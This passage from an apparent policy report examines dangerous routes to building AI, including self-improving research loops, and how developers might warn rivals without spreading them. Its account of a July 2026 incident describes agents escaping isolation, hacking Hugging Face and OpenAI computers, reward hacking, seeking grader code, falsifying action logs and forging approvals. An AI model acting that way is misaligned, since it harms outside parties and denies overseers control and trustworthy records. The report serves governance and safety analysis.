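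The halt is also rated as if countries had already managed to set it up, while the other scenarios include many of their likely failures. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be hard to implement and might last for decades. It also has a medium risk of lock-in, perhaps because a body able to stop AI development everywhere would be very powerful. They make a more modest case for building the off switch before deciding whether to use it, since even governments that doubt AI will escape control might want to be able to stop a dangerous project.

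## Which ways of building AI are considered dangerous, and how are they identified?

A government that wants to stop dangerous AI projects without stopping all AI can judge projects partly by their size, but how developers build a system also matters. A design route is a way of building AI that could lead to a highly capable general system. It can be an architecture (the basic structure of a model), a training method, or a division of labour between AI and human researchers. Five routes come up most often in the debate, and they overlap enough that one company can follow all of them at once.

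### AI that runs the whole research cycle

If AI designs, trains and tests its own successor, people lose their chances to catch mistakes along the way. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also warns in its *Technical primer* on how companies use AI to build AI (November 2026) that faster research could produce models useful for hacking or biological weapons before anyone has measured those abilities or built safeguards. It expects each generation of AI to shape the next one more as AI does more of the work.

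Anthropic estimates that AI already leads about a quarter of its research. Scribner (2026) reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that an OpenAI employee described the training of new experimental models there as largely automated, though people still direct the experiments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) attributes much faster progress since about the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build AI, and thinks companies should pursue this "very carefully, if at all".

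Others doubt that the loop is real, or that it is dangerous by itself. Scribner notes that crossing the threshold would not itself be a disaster, and that researchers mainly fear it in combination with misbehaving agents and weak human control. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the idea speculative and asks what the "self" in it refers to, which is a fair question, since what improves today is a whole company, including its staff and computers. He also points out that Anthropic commissioned and redacted METR's report while preparing to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. That is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI is doing more of the research. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far the automation could go, and *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from Georgetown University's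 research centre CSET, sets out the assumptions behind their disagreement.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Much of the evidence on the next three routes comes from one incident. In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. On July 8 some of them found a way to use an internal service to leave messages that other agents could read.

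Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). They also took control of a group of research computers at OpenAI, though nobody had told them to attack either company. OpenAI did not notice the takeover until July 19.

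The agents were trying to cheat. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the answers, so they went looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

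About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test. Moody (2026) objects to the common description of such agents as "rogue" in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* because it treats software as a person and hides other important issues. One of those issues was the developer's choice of tasks, rewards and safeguards.

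### Agents trained by reward over long tasks

In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt a task many times and strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The score usually measures the result better than it measures the method, so training can strengthen cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. About a decade ago, a program learning to play a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. An agent that works for days with access to real computers has many more ways to cheat, and some can hurt people outside the task.

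OpenAI found that agents increasingly looked for hidden files and grading code during a training run that contributed to the experimental model. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to try similar things in July. The agents also rarely gave up, and some of those that spent longest on a task tried increasingly risky approaches.

The problem is not limited to OpenAI. In a separate July test at Britain's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

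OpenAI thinks better training can fix this. It is expanding its use of graders that check how an agent completed a task and reward it for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should help, but an agent can also try to fool a grader that checks its methods. In July the agents expected such a check, and at least 20% of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% falsified some entries, though only in small trials.

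### Models whose reasoning people cannot read

Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they act. People or other AI models can monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. Supervisors would lose one of their best tools if a model reasoned in internal numbers instead, or if its written reasoning no longer matched what it did. The AI Security Institute warned in another *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring methods could become less effective as AI develops.

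The Hugging Face incident shows what developers would lose if they could not read agents' reasoning. OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' reasoning during these tests. When it later ran its current monitor on the records, it found that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The agents showed little sign of disguising their reasoning, even while they were trying to falsify their actions, and one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"

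Readable reasoning is only a partial safeguard, because people may not have time to read it. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. The researchers did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. A developer can thus lose the ability to follow its models' reasoning without changing their architecture, because the models produce too much of it.

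### Large groups of cooperating agents

Agents that share discoveries can do things none of them could do alone. In the July incident, some agents looked for weaknesses while others searched for passwords or coordinated the work. One agent sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Others ran experiments because the results might help the group, even though the experiments were likely to ruin their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues think even a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have matched some of the group's achievements.

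Amodei worries that a more capable group of AI agents, with a similar disregard for its instructions, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a personal judgement, and the actual group was less disciplined than Amodei's phrase "fanatically devoted collective" suggests. Agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in.

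OpenAI does not consider communication between agents a problem in itself, and it trains some agents to work in teams. It believes the unauthorized cooperation grew out of this training. The more specific danger may be that agents accept instructions from one another. One agent had written, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," but it carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

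### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, places the danger in a combination of three properties. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines them roughly as follows:

- Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks or complex actions without much human oversight. A self-driving car has it.
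- Generality is the ability to do and learn many things, including things the developer did not train for. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, has it.
- Intelligence is performance at the level of a human expert. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has it in one field.

A system with all three properties could replace people entirely, including the people who are supposed to control it. Aguirre would let developers train a system that is strong in one property without special permission. They would have to register a system that is strong in two, and a government would have to approve their safety plan for a system that is strong in all three. Training above certain compute limits would be illegal until an international agreement allowed it.

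In early 2025 Aguirre thought that autonomy lagged behind the other two properties. Autonomy has improved a great deal since then, and some agents in the July incident had budgets large enough to run for many days. Today's frontier agents probably meet all three definitions, so Aguirre's highest ordinary category would now cover products that companies routinely sell. Having all three properties helps explain why these systems are hard to control, but it no longer distinguishes a few unusual projects from the rest.

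Amodei (2026) disagrees with Aguirre about what to do. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers can build powerful AI safely if they choose their methods carefully, and that stopping would be infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build it first.

### Designs proposed as safer

Aguirre's alternative is "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three properties or has it only weakly. It includes systems that excel at one scientific task, and general systems that answer questions but do not act. Developers could also connect several limited components so that people can see how they work together. Aguirre does not claim that tools are always safe, but compares Tool AI to a chainsaw and AI that strongly combines all three properties to a pet tiger.

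If a tool acts by itself, Aguirre wants a numerical guarantee of how likely it is to exceed its limits. Ideally, this would be a mathematical proof that, for example, a person can always shut the system down. Researchers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but proving something like this about a large AI model is far more ambitious.

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a related design called Scientist AI. It would model the world without having a goal of changing it. One part would develop theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. Scientist AI could help human researchers, or check an agent's planned actions and block any that seemed too likely to cause harm.

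Neither design fully prevents self-improvement, because a system that only answers questions can still explain how to build a better AI. If people follow its advice, much of the feedback loop remains, although it runs at human speed. Someone could also turn the tool into an agent by writing a small program that carries out the steps it suggests and sends each answer back as a new question. Aguirre partly anticipates this by requiring that a "passive" system stay passive even after modest changes, a test that many existing chatbots would probably fail.

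Tools may also be less useful than agents, so a company that gives up agents could lose customers. Aguirre accepts that medical progress would be slower. But he argues that people can build more powerful systems later and still get almost all the benefits, whereas they may be unable to undo a disaster. This argument is stronger if every leading developer waits.

### How researchers identify a dangerous route

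Researchers can identify a danger through theoretical argument before anyone has built the system. Good described the research loop some sixty years before companies began to automate their research. But theory is little help in predicting timing, as Good's mistaken forecast shows, and a plausible argument may concern a design that never works.

Capability tests show what a model can do now, but they can miss whether it would do so without permission. In tests reported in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success rate at copying themselves rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but the institute had found no evidence that any model had tried this spontaneously.

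A threshold is a test result that triggers an action. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company won't release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has reduced the risk enough. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

A threshold only works if people can tell when a model has crossed it. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that OpenAI needed to explain its threshold if such an attack did not count as Critical. Another commentator thought Critical might require a more serious kind of software flaw. In August OpenAI concluded that it could not "rule out" Critical hacking ability in its upcoming Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI to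 rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework.

Controlled experiments can separate possible causes. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would break into the systems around it while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and supporting software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This is strong evidence that the conditions around a model matter, but it doesn't show which part of the training produced the behaviour. To learn that, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the suspect method, which would be expensive at full scale and might produce a dangerous model.

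Incident investigators study real behaviour, including behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, where they studied about 1,300 transcripts and traced messages to the agents that wrote them. They differ slightly from OpenAI on what drove the attack. OpenAI names looking up solutions online as a primary driver, while the investigators think the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer.

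The investigation was much less useful for identifying which way of building AI led to the behaviour. Its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the experimental model. Those details would help other developers avoid the same mistake, but could also help them build a similar model. METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and allow deeper investigations of the worst ones.

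Early warnings also help only if they reach the right people. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and the internet. In early July, the company repaired the affected service after an outage, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted its tests. The people handling the repair did not know how important the messages were. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold.

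### Where routine automation becomes self-improvement

Banning or licensing recursive self-improvement (RSI) would require distinguishing it from ordinary programming with AI. *IST Launches RSI Initiative*, from the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology (IST), announces an $875,000 project to help make that distinction. IST points out that there is no agreement on which signs of self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. It plans to work with developers, evaluators and governments on risk thresholds and procedures for escalating concerns.

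In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, IST's first essay from the project, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true RSI and which "configurations" need stronger safeguards. This framing shifts attention from the model to its position in the research process. The same model might be a harmless assistant at one company but have permission at another to start training runs and choose which successor to keep.

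Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, turns the same idea into five levels.

| Level | What AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
| 2 | Automatically improves something towards a fixed goal | Isolate the system and keep logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes the system's structure | Limit its resources and permissions; require outside tests |
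| 4 | Does most of the research | Require a special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Carries out full RSI | Ban unsupervised development; require top security and joint international assessment |

The essay also recommends that no single system control every stage of the research loop. For example, an AI that proposes a change should not also judge whether the change worked. The essay criticizes OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals for relying on a model's capabilities and potential for catastrophe instead of breaking the loop into parts.

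Company thresholds rely mostly on capability and speed. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

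*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (May 2026) criticizes OpenAI's framework for not explaining how a superhuman research scientist differs from existing models that are superhuman at narrower tasks. It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked danger for which no outside body had evaluated GPT-5.5, and that this lack of outside evaluation is a problem for any threshold that could stop a company's main business.

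Anthropic's 2025 policy had one threshold for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and a higher one for AI that could fit two years of progress into one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy originally committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has chapters on a safety roadmap and on risk reports with external review, and covers the old safety levels only in an appendix.

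A speed threshold applies whatever method a company uses, but it might not be crossed until the acceleration is under way. A rule about how the company divides the work can apply earlier, although a company might technically comply by keeping a person who approves everything. Using both would cover some of the gaps in each.

### Is there a distinct route to name?

Capability may come mostly from larger models and thousands of small improvements. If so, a list of dangerous designs would be of little use, because each improvement would look harmless on its own and a developer could replace any forbidden one with another. Anthropic says its own progress comes mostly from people and models scaling things up and fixing what breaks, which supports this view. The Hugging Face incident also supports it, because the experimental model was similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of Sol also took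 part.

This objection is probably right about capability. None of the five routes depends on a single secret discovery, and leading companies already pursue all of them in their normal work.

Danger depends on how a model is trained, set up and monitored as well as on its capability. OpenAI could greatly change how often the same model broke into other systems by changing its instructions and supporting software. Companies can also decide whether agents may communicate, whether rewards favour stopping when a task is impossible, and whether anyone monitors the agents' reasoning. Dangerous ways of organizing AI research are therefore easier to name than dangerous algorithms, because people can describe these choices and warn others about them without knowing exactly where the model's abilities came from.

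A list of dangerous designs would need regular updates. Letting agents share notes might be safe with a weak model but dangerous with a stronger one, and researchers may recognize an important breakthrough only afterwards. Rules about particular methods therefore cannot replace limits on overall capability or speed. Amodei's proposed legislation includes both, with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a separate principle for pacing frontier AI development in general.

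### A borderline case

Most definitions of recursive self-improvement exclude cases where an AI proposes experiments to improve its successor but carries out only those that a human researcher approves. For example, the definition in *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) requires an AI to propose, carry out, evaluate and integrate changes without human involvement. The AI Security Institute reports that AI already proposes and tests its own ideas in some projects, while people decide which ideas to pursue.

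| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute: no human intervention | Automated research, but not full RSI |
| Ginns and colleagues: all four steps without people | Not RSI, if approval is a real decision |
| Huxiu's levels | Level 3, or level 4 if AI does most of the work |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Crossed if the AI is a superhuman scientist or makes progress five times as fast |
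| Anthropic's higher 2025 threshold | Crossed if two years of progress take one |

Human approval does not prevent an AI from crossing a threshold defined by the speed of progress. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic, with people still in charge, was already making about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace. This estimate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 2025 threshold, because METR measured test scores and the threshold used a different measure and baseline.

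When an AI helps build another AI, Aguirre's method of counting compute includes the compute that went into the first AI's contribution, but stops counting back where a person made a significant change. Suppose an AI trained with 6 × 10^26 operations designs a successor whose own training takes 5 × 10^26. If a researcher approves the design unchanged, the total is 1.1 × 10^27, which is above Aguirre's limit of 10^27. If the researcher substantially redesigns it, only the successor's 5 × 10^26 counts.

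A group of Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted a stricter rule, under which no AI could copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, so approval alone would not be enough.

The value of approval depends on how much thought goes into it. A researcher who spends four hours a day reviewing ten proposals from an AI has 24 minutes for each. If the AI sends 300, each gets 48 seconds, and the researcher will probably approve most of them without understanding them. Inspectors could ask how often reviewers reject proposals, whether they can explain their decisions, and who evaluates the results. If reviewers regularly reject proposals and someone independent checks the outcomes, level 3 restrictions seem reasonable. If they approve nearly everything, a regulator should treat the arrangement as close to full RSI.

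The approval must also come from a person. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent accepted another agent's message as authorization. Moody describes an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI agents that had taken over an old German-language wiki impersonated its human administrator. A company that relies on human approval therefore needs an approval method that its agents cannot forge.

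## Can rivals warn each other about dangerous designs without spreading them?

Suppose a developer finds that a new way of training agents makes them far better at research but also makes them hide their mistakes. Its rivals may be about to try the same method, so it has good reason to warn them. If it describes the method precisely, they will know what to avoid but also how to use it, and one of them may decide that the better research is worth the risk. If it says only that some training methods are dangerous, nobody can act on the warning, and rivals may suspect a trick to slow them down.

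The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named this kind of problem in *Information Hazards*. An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be detailed, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or a general idea, such as using a nuclear chain reaction to power a bomb. Even drawing attention to public information can be harmful. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that the group had noticed biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about how easy they were to make. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer bought in Kabul.

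### Four things a warning can contain

A warning can reveal that a danger exists, how to recognise it, how to guard against it, or how to produce it. The table shows how these differ, with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as the example.

| Information | What OpenAI could tell a rival | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Agents that could message one another attacked another company during a hacking test | Rivals check their own agents | Rivals learn roughly how capable OpenAI's agents are |
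| Recognition | Agents begin to search for grading code, leave notes in shared storage or alter their logs | Rivals and inspectors look for the same signs | Developers or models learn to hide the signs |
| Protection | Monitor agents' reasoning live, and reward them for stopping when a task is broken | Accidents become rarer everywhere | A safer agent may also be a more useful one |
| Production | The rewards, tasks and training data that made the agents so persistent and cooperative | Researchers can study the cause | Anyone with enough compute can build such agents |

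OpenAI has published much of this, but it redacted some of the production details from the outside investigation.

Warning that a danger exists helps developers who would otherwise have stumbled into it. The sender usually loses little by giving the warning, unless the danger comes with a benefit. If a dangerous training method also doubles the speed of research, the most valuable information may be that it works, because a rival then knows that the search is worth the money. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible, which had been very uncertain for anyone thinking of building one.

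Signs of danger are most useful to evaluators and inspectors, but they become less useful as more people learn them. A developer that knows what inspectors look for can hide it. Models can learn the signs too, because published tests often end up in their training data or where they can find them by searching the web. The agents in the July attack, for instance, had read a paper about the test they were taking. Evaluators therefore have reason to share some tests privately.

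Protective methods help almost everyone, since a rival's accident could hurt the whole world, but they can also speed up AI development. For example, training models on human feedback, which researchers developed partly as a safety technique, helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. Defenders also often need the same skills as attackers. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that closed American models had refused to help the company defend itself in July, so it used an open Chinese model.

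A warning about a dangerous design should normally leave out the method for producing it, because the method mainly helps people who want to use it. The exception is when a rival doubts the warning, as it has reason to do if it cannot check the claim. The best check may be to reproduce the dangerous result. The sender could give the method to a few evaluators whom both sides trust, and they could confirm the danger without revealing how to create it. The United States and China have not set up such a group.

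A warning can reveal information even without an explanation. In the 1970s, American law forbade officials from giving France nuclear weapon designs. Richard Ullman's *The Covert French Connection* (1989) revealed that they used "negative guidance" instead. French scientists described their plans, and the Americans indicated when they were on the wrong track. A developer that warns rivals away from one design after another gives them similar guidance about the designs that remain. If it warns them away from a design because the design is too powerful, it also confirms that the design works.

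### Openness between rivals

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considered how openness would affect a race to advanced AI. Openness about safety methods and a developer's goals seemed to him beneficial in both the short and long run. Sharing source code and scientific results would spread the benefits of AI sooner, but it could also narrow the gap between competitors just as AI became dangerous, leaving the leader less time for precautions.

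The race model of Armstrong and colleagues can make this more exact. They found that teams take the fewest risks when nobody knows anyone's capability, but a developer that warns its rivals gives up some of that ignorance, so the relevant case is the one in which capabilities are public. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. Two changes to the model, which its authors did not make, allow it to represent warnings:

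- k is the cost of safety, meaning how much capability a team gives up to be completely safe. In the original model k is 1.
- Enmity, e, depends on how bad a disaster would be. If a team values its own success at W, a rival's success at R and a disaster at D, then e = (W − R) / (W − D).

If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can just beat it by choosing s − Δ/k. The second team gains nothing by doing so when its own chance of a safe success is worth no more than the leader's:

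s − Δ/k = s(1 − e)

so the leader can afford a safety level of

s = Δ / (ke)

up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Suppose the leader starts with Δ = 0.2, k = 1, W = 1, R = 0.5 and D = 0, which makes e = 0.5.

| What the leader shares | Δ | k | e | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% |
| A production method that halves its lead | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 80% |
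| A protective method that halves the cost of safety | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| A warning that convinces both teams that disaster is worse (D = −1) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| The same warning, with hints that halve the lead | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 60% |

In the last row, the hints cancel the whole benefit of the warning. A warning makes this race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. The numbers are invented, and the calculation makes the strong assumption that the rival believes the warning. The leader could also use the calculation as an excuse to keep everything secret, since a company can always say that its lead makes it safe. But secrecy has no safety benefit if the leader would not use its lead to take precautions.

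A warning also reveals how advanced its sender's AI is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modelled the effects of revealing capabilities in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, comparing races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. They found that the effects depend on factors such as how much a small advantage matters and how evenly matched the rivals are. Two states that discover they are level may both cut corners on safety, whereas a leader that discovers it is far ahead has less need to. So the same incident report could be harmless from a state that is far ahead and dangerous from a close competitor. A sender could reveal less about its capabilities by reporting the behaviour without the test scores, or by letting a group of companies report incidents without naming the one responsible.

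*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assesses each area by whether joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or let a partner do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software. The most suitable areas were shared protocols, which are agreed procedures for work such as testing models, and research on ways to verify commitments. Neither requires much knowledge of how to build a better model, and it makes sense to develop verification tools together because both sides have to trust them. Joint work on evaluations or computing infrastructure can require partners to reveal more. A test of hacking ability, for example, shows which kinds of attack its designers fear and gives a developer something to train towards.

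These criteria apply to areas of research, not individual messages. Two governments could safely write a procedure for reporting AI incidents and then find that the reports are too sensitive to send.

### Atomic secrecy, Asilomar and software flaws

The United States tried strict secrecy with atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of "restricted data" that covered almost everything about making atomic weapons and the materials for them. This information was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen thought of it, and officials could release only what they judged safe.

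Secrecy did not stop the rival that worried Washington most. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and tested a bomb in August 1949. Secrecy may well have delayed countries without good spies. The law also cut off Britain, a partner in the wartime project, which tested its own bomb in 1952. People who are denied a technology also tend to doubt that safety is the real reason. At the September 2026 Security Council meeting, according to Roytburg, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

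Censoring a detail could even draw attention to it. Six days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the atomic bomb project, to show scientists what they could discuss. An early printing mentioned that a by-product had unexpectedly slowed a plutonium reactor. The censors removed this from a later edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two could see that it mattered.

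Sharing protective methods was more successful, though not simple. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some nuclear weapons with coded locks that prevent unauthorized use. A Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech in 1962, partly hoping the Soviet Union would adopt it too. The speech explained what the locks were for but not how to build a warhead. Decades later, the Bush administration considered giving Pakistan such locks but decided against it. Sanger and Broad (2007) reported in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* that Pakistani officials had worried that American devices might contain a hidden "kill switch". A state may suspect a rival's safety software for the same reason, so it is often better to share the principle and let the recipient build its own version.

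Biologists took a more open approach in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. In 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that named particular experiments, including putting DNA from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria, and asked scientists everywhere to postpone them. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed that the types of experiment they judged riskier would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and that some experiments should not be done at all. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded.

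Asilomar is the closest precedent for naming dangerous design routes, because Berg and colleagues described kinds of dangerous experiment instead of waiting for one to go wrong. It worked partly because a small community did most of the research, largely with public money, and had little to lose from a few months' delay. AI companies have far more money at stake. The organizers also left biological weapons off the agenda. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organization that used the new techniques to develop such weapons. Researchers who wanted to avoid an accident held back from the listed experiments, but the list could not stop a government that wanted weapons.

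Computer security researchers use a compromise called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a software flaw tells the company that makes the software, then waits a fixed time, often 90 days, before publishing the details. The delay gives the company time to repair the flaw before the details are public, and the deadline discourages it from ignoring the problem.

In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that matches website names to computer addresses. Software makers secretly prepared repairs and released them together on July 8. Kaminsky announced that the flaw was serious, but he withheld the details and asked other researchers not to speculate for a month. One of them publicly guessed what it was, and a security company accidentally confirmed the guess. The secrecy had given engineers several months to write the repairs, but it lasted only 13 days after others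 learned there was a flaw to find.

Telling a government first creates a different risk. The NSA kept a flaw in Windows secret for years to use it for spying. Someone stole the agency's tools, and in 2017 the WannaCry attack used one of them to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. A state that receives a warning about a dangerous way of building AI might also decide to try it.

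Coordinated disclosure depends on someone being able to install a repair. A dangerous design has no equivalent repair, because each developer has to avoid it and keep avoiding it after the details become public. A 90-day deadline for publishing those details would make little sense unless researchers expected to have a safeguard by then.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

AI developers have had to make these choices. On December 5, 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and told the US government first.

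The companies disclosed that the danger existed and how to guard against it. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their move to those standards to the first half of 2027. They did not describe their methods or name the affected algorithms, although naming the algorithms would have helped people recognise their own exposure. They also restricted access to the findings and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping others develop new attacks.

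On December 2, before the announcement, the NSA had already urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The Record (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US government, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but saw no immediate threat. Having a second body vouch for a warning without publishing the details is a useful way to make it credible. But Britain is an ally, and none of these accounts mentions a separate warning to China, where many networks presumably rely on the same algorithms.

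The names were withheld, but the Financial Times soon reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that banks use online, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). That reassured many people, but it also let anyone looking for the weaknesses rule out RSA-2048. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. A vague warning can thus cause losses for people who turn out to be safe, because they cannot tell whether it applies to them.

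The announcement revealed that AI models can find such weaknesses, a hint about production that the companies could hardly have left out. Two companies did this separately, so other developers with similar models may be able to do it too. This suggests that secrecy will allow time to replace the old algorithms but won't hide the methods permanently.

Officials and researchers disagreed about what to do with that time. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' joint statement did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slower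 research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The NSA's request is easier to defend for the attack methods than for work on stronger cryptography, which would help the people at risk.

This was a relatively easy case because a replacement already existed. The United States had published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and a bank can adopt them without knowing what is wrong with its old algorithms. A developer that knew of a safer and equally effective alternative to a dangerous training method could likewise publish the alternative without giving the reason. For most design routes that worry researchers, such as automating the whole research cycle, no equally effective alternative is known.

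### The US-China channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about AI incidents. They held their first dialogue on AI that month as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue in November and create a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline.

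The comparison overstates how developed the channel was. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

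Some people in China wanted to settle these points in November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, a social-media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, suggested that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one side failed to report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that the September talks had been too short to cover such details.

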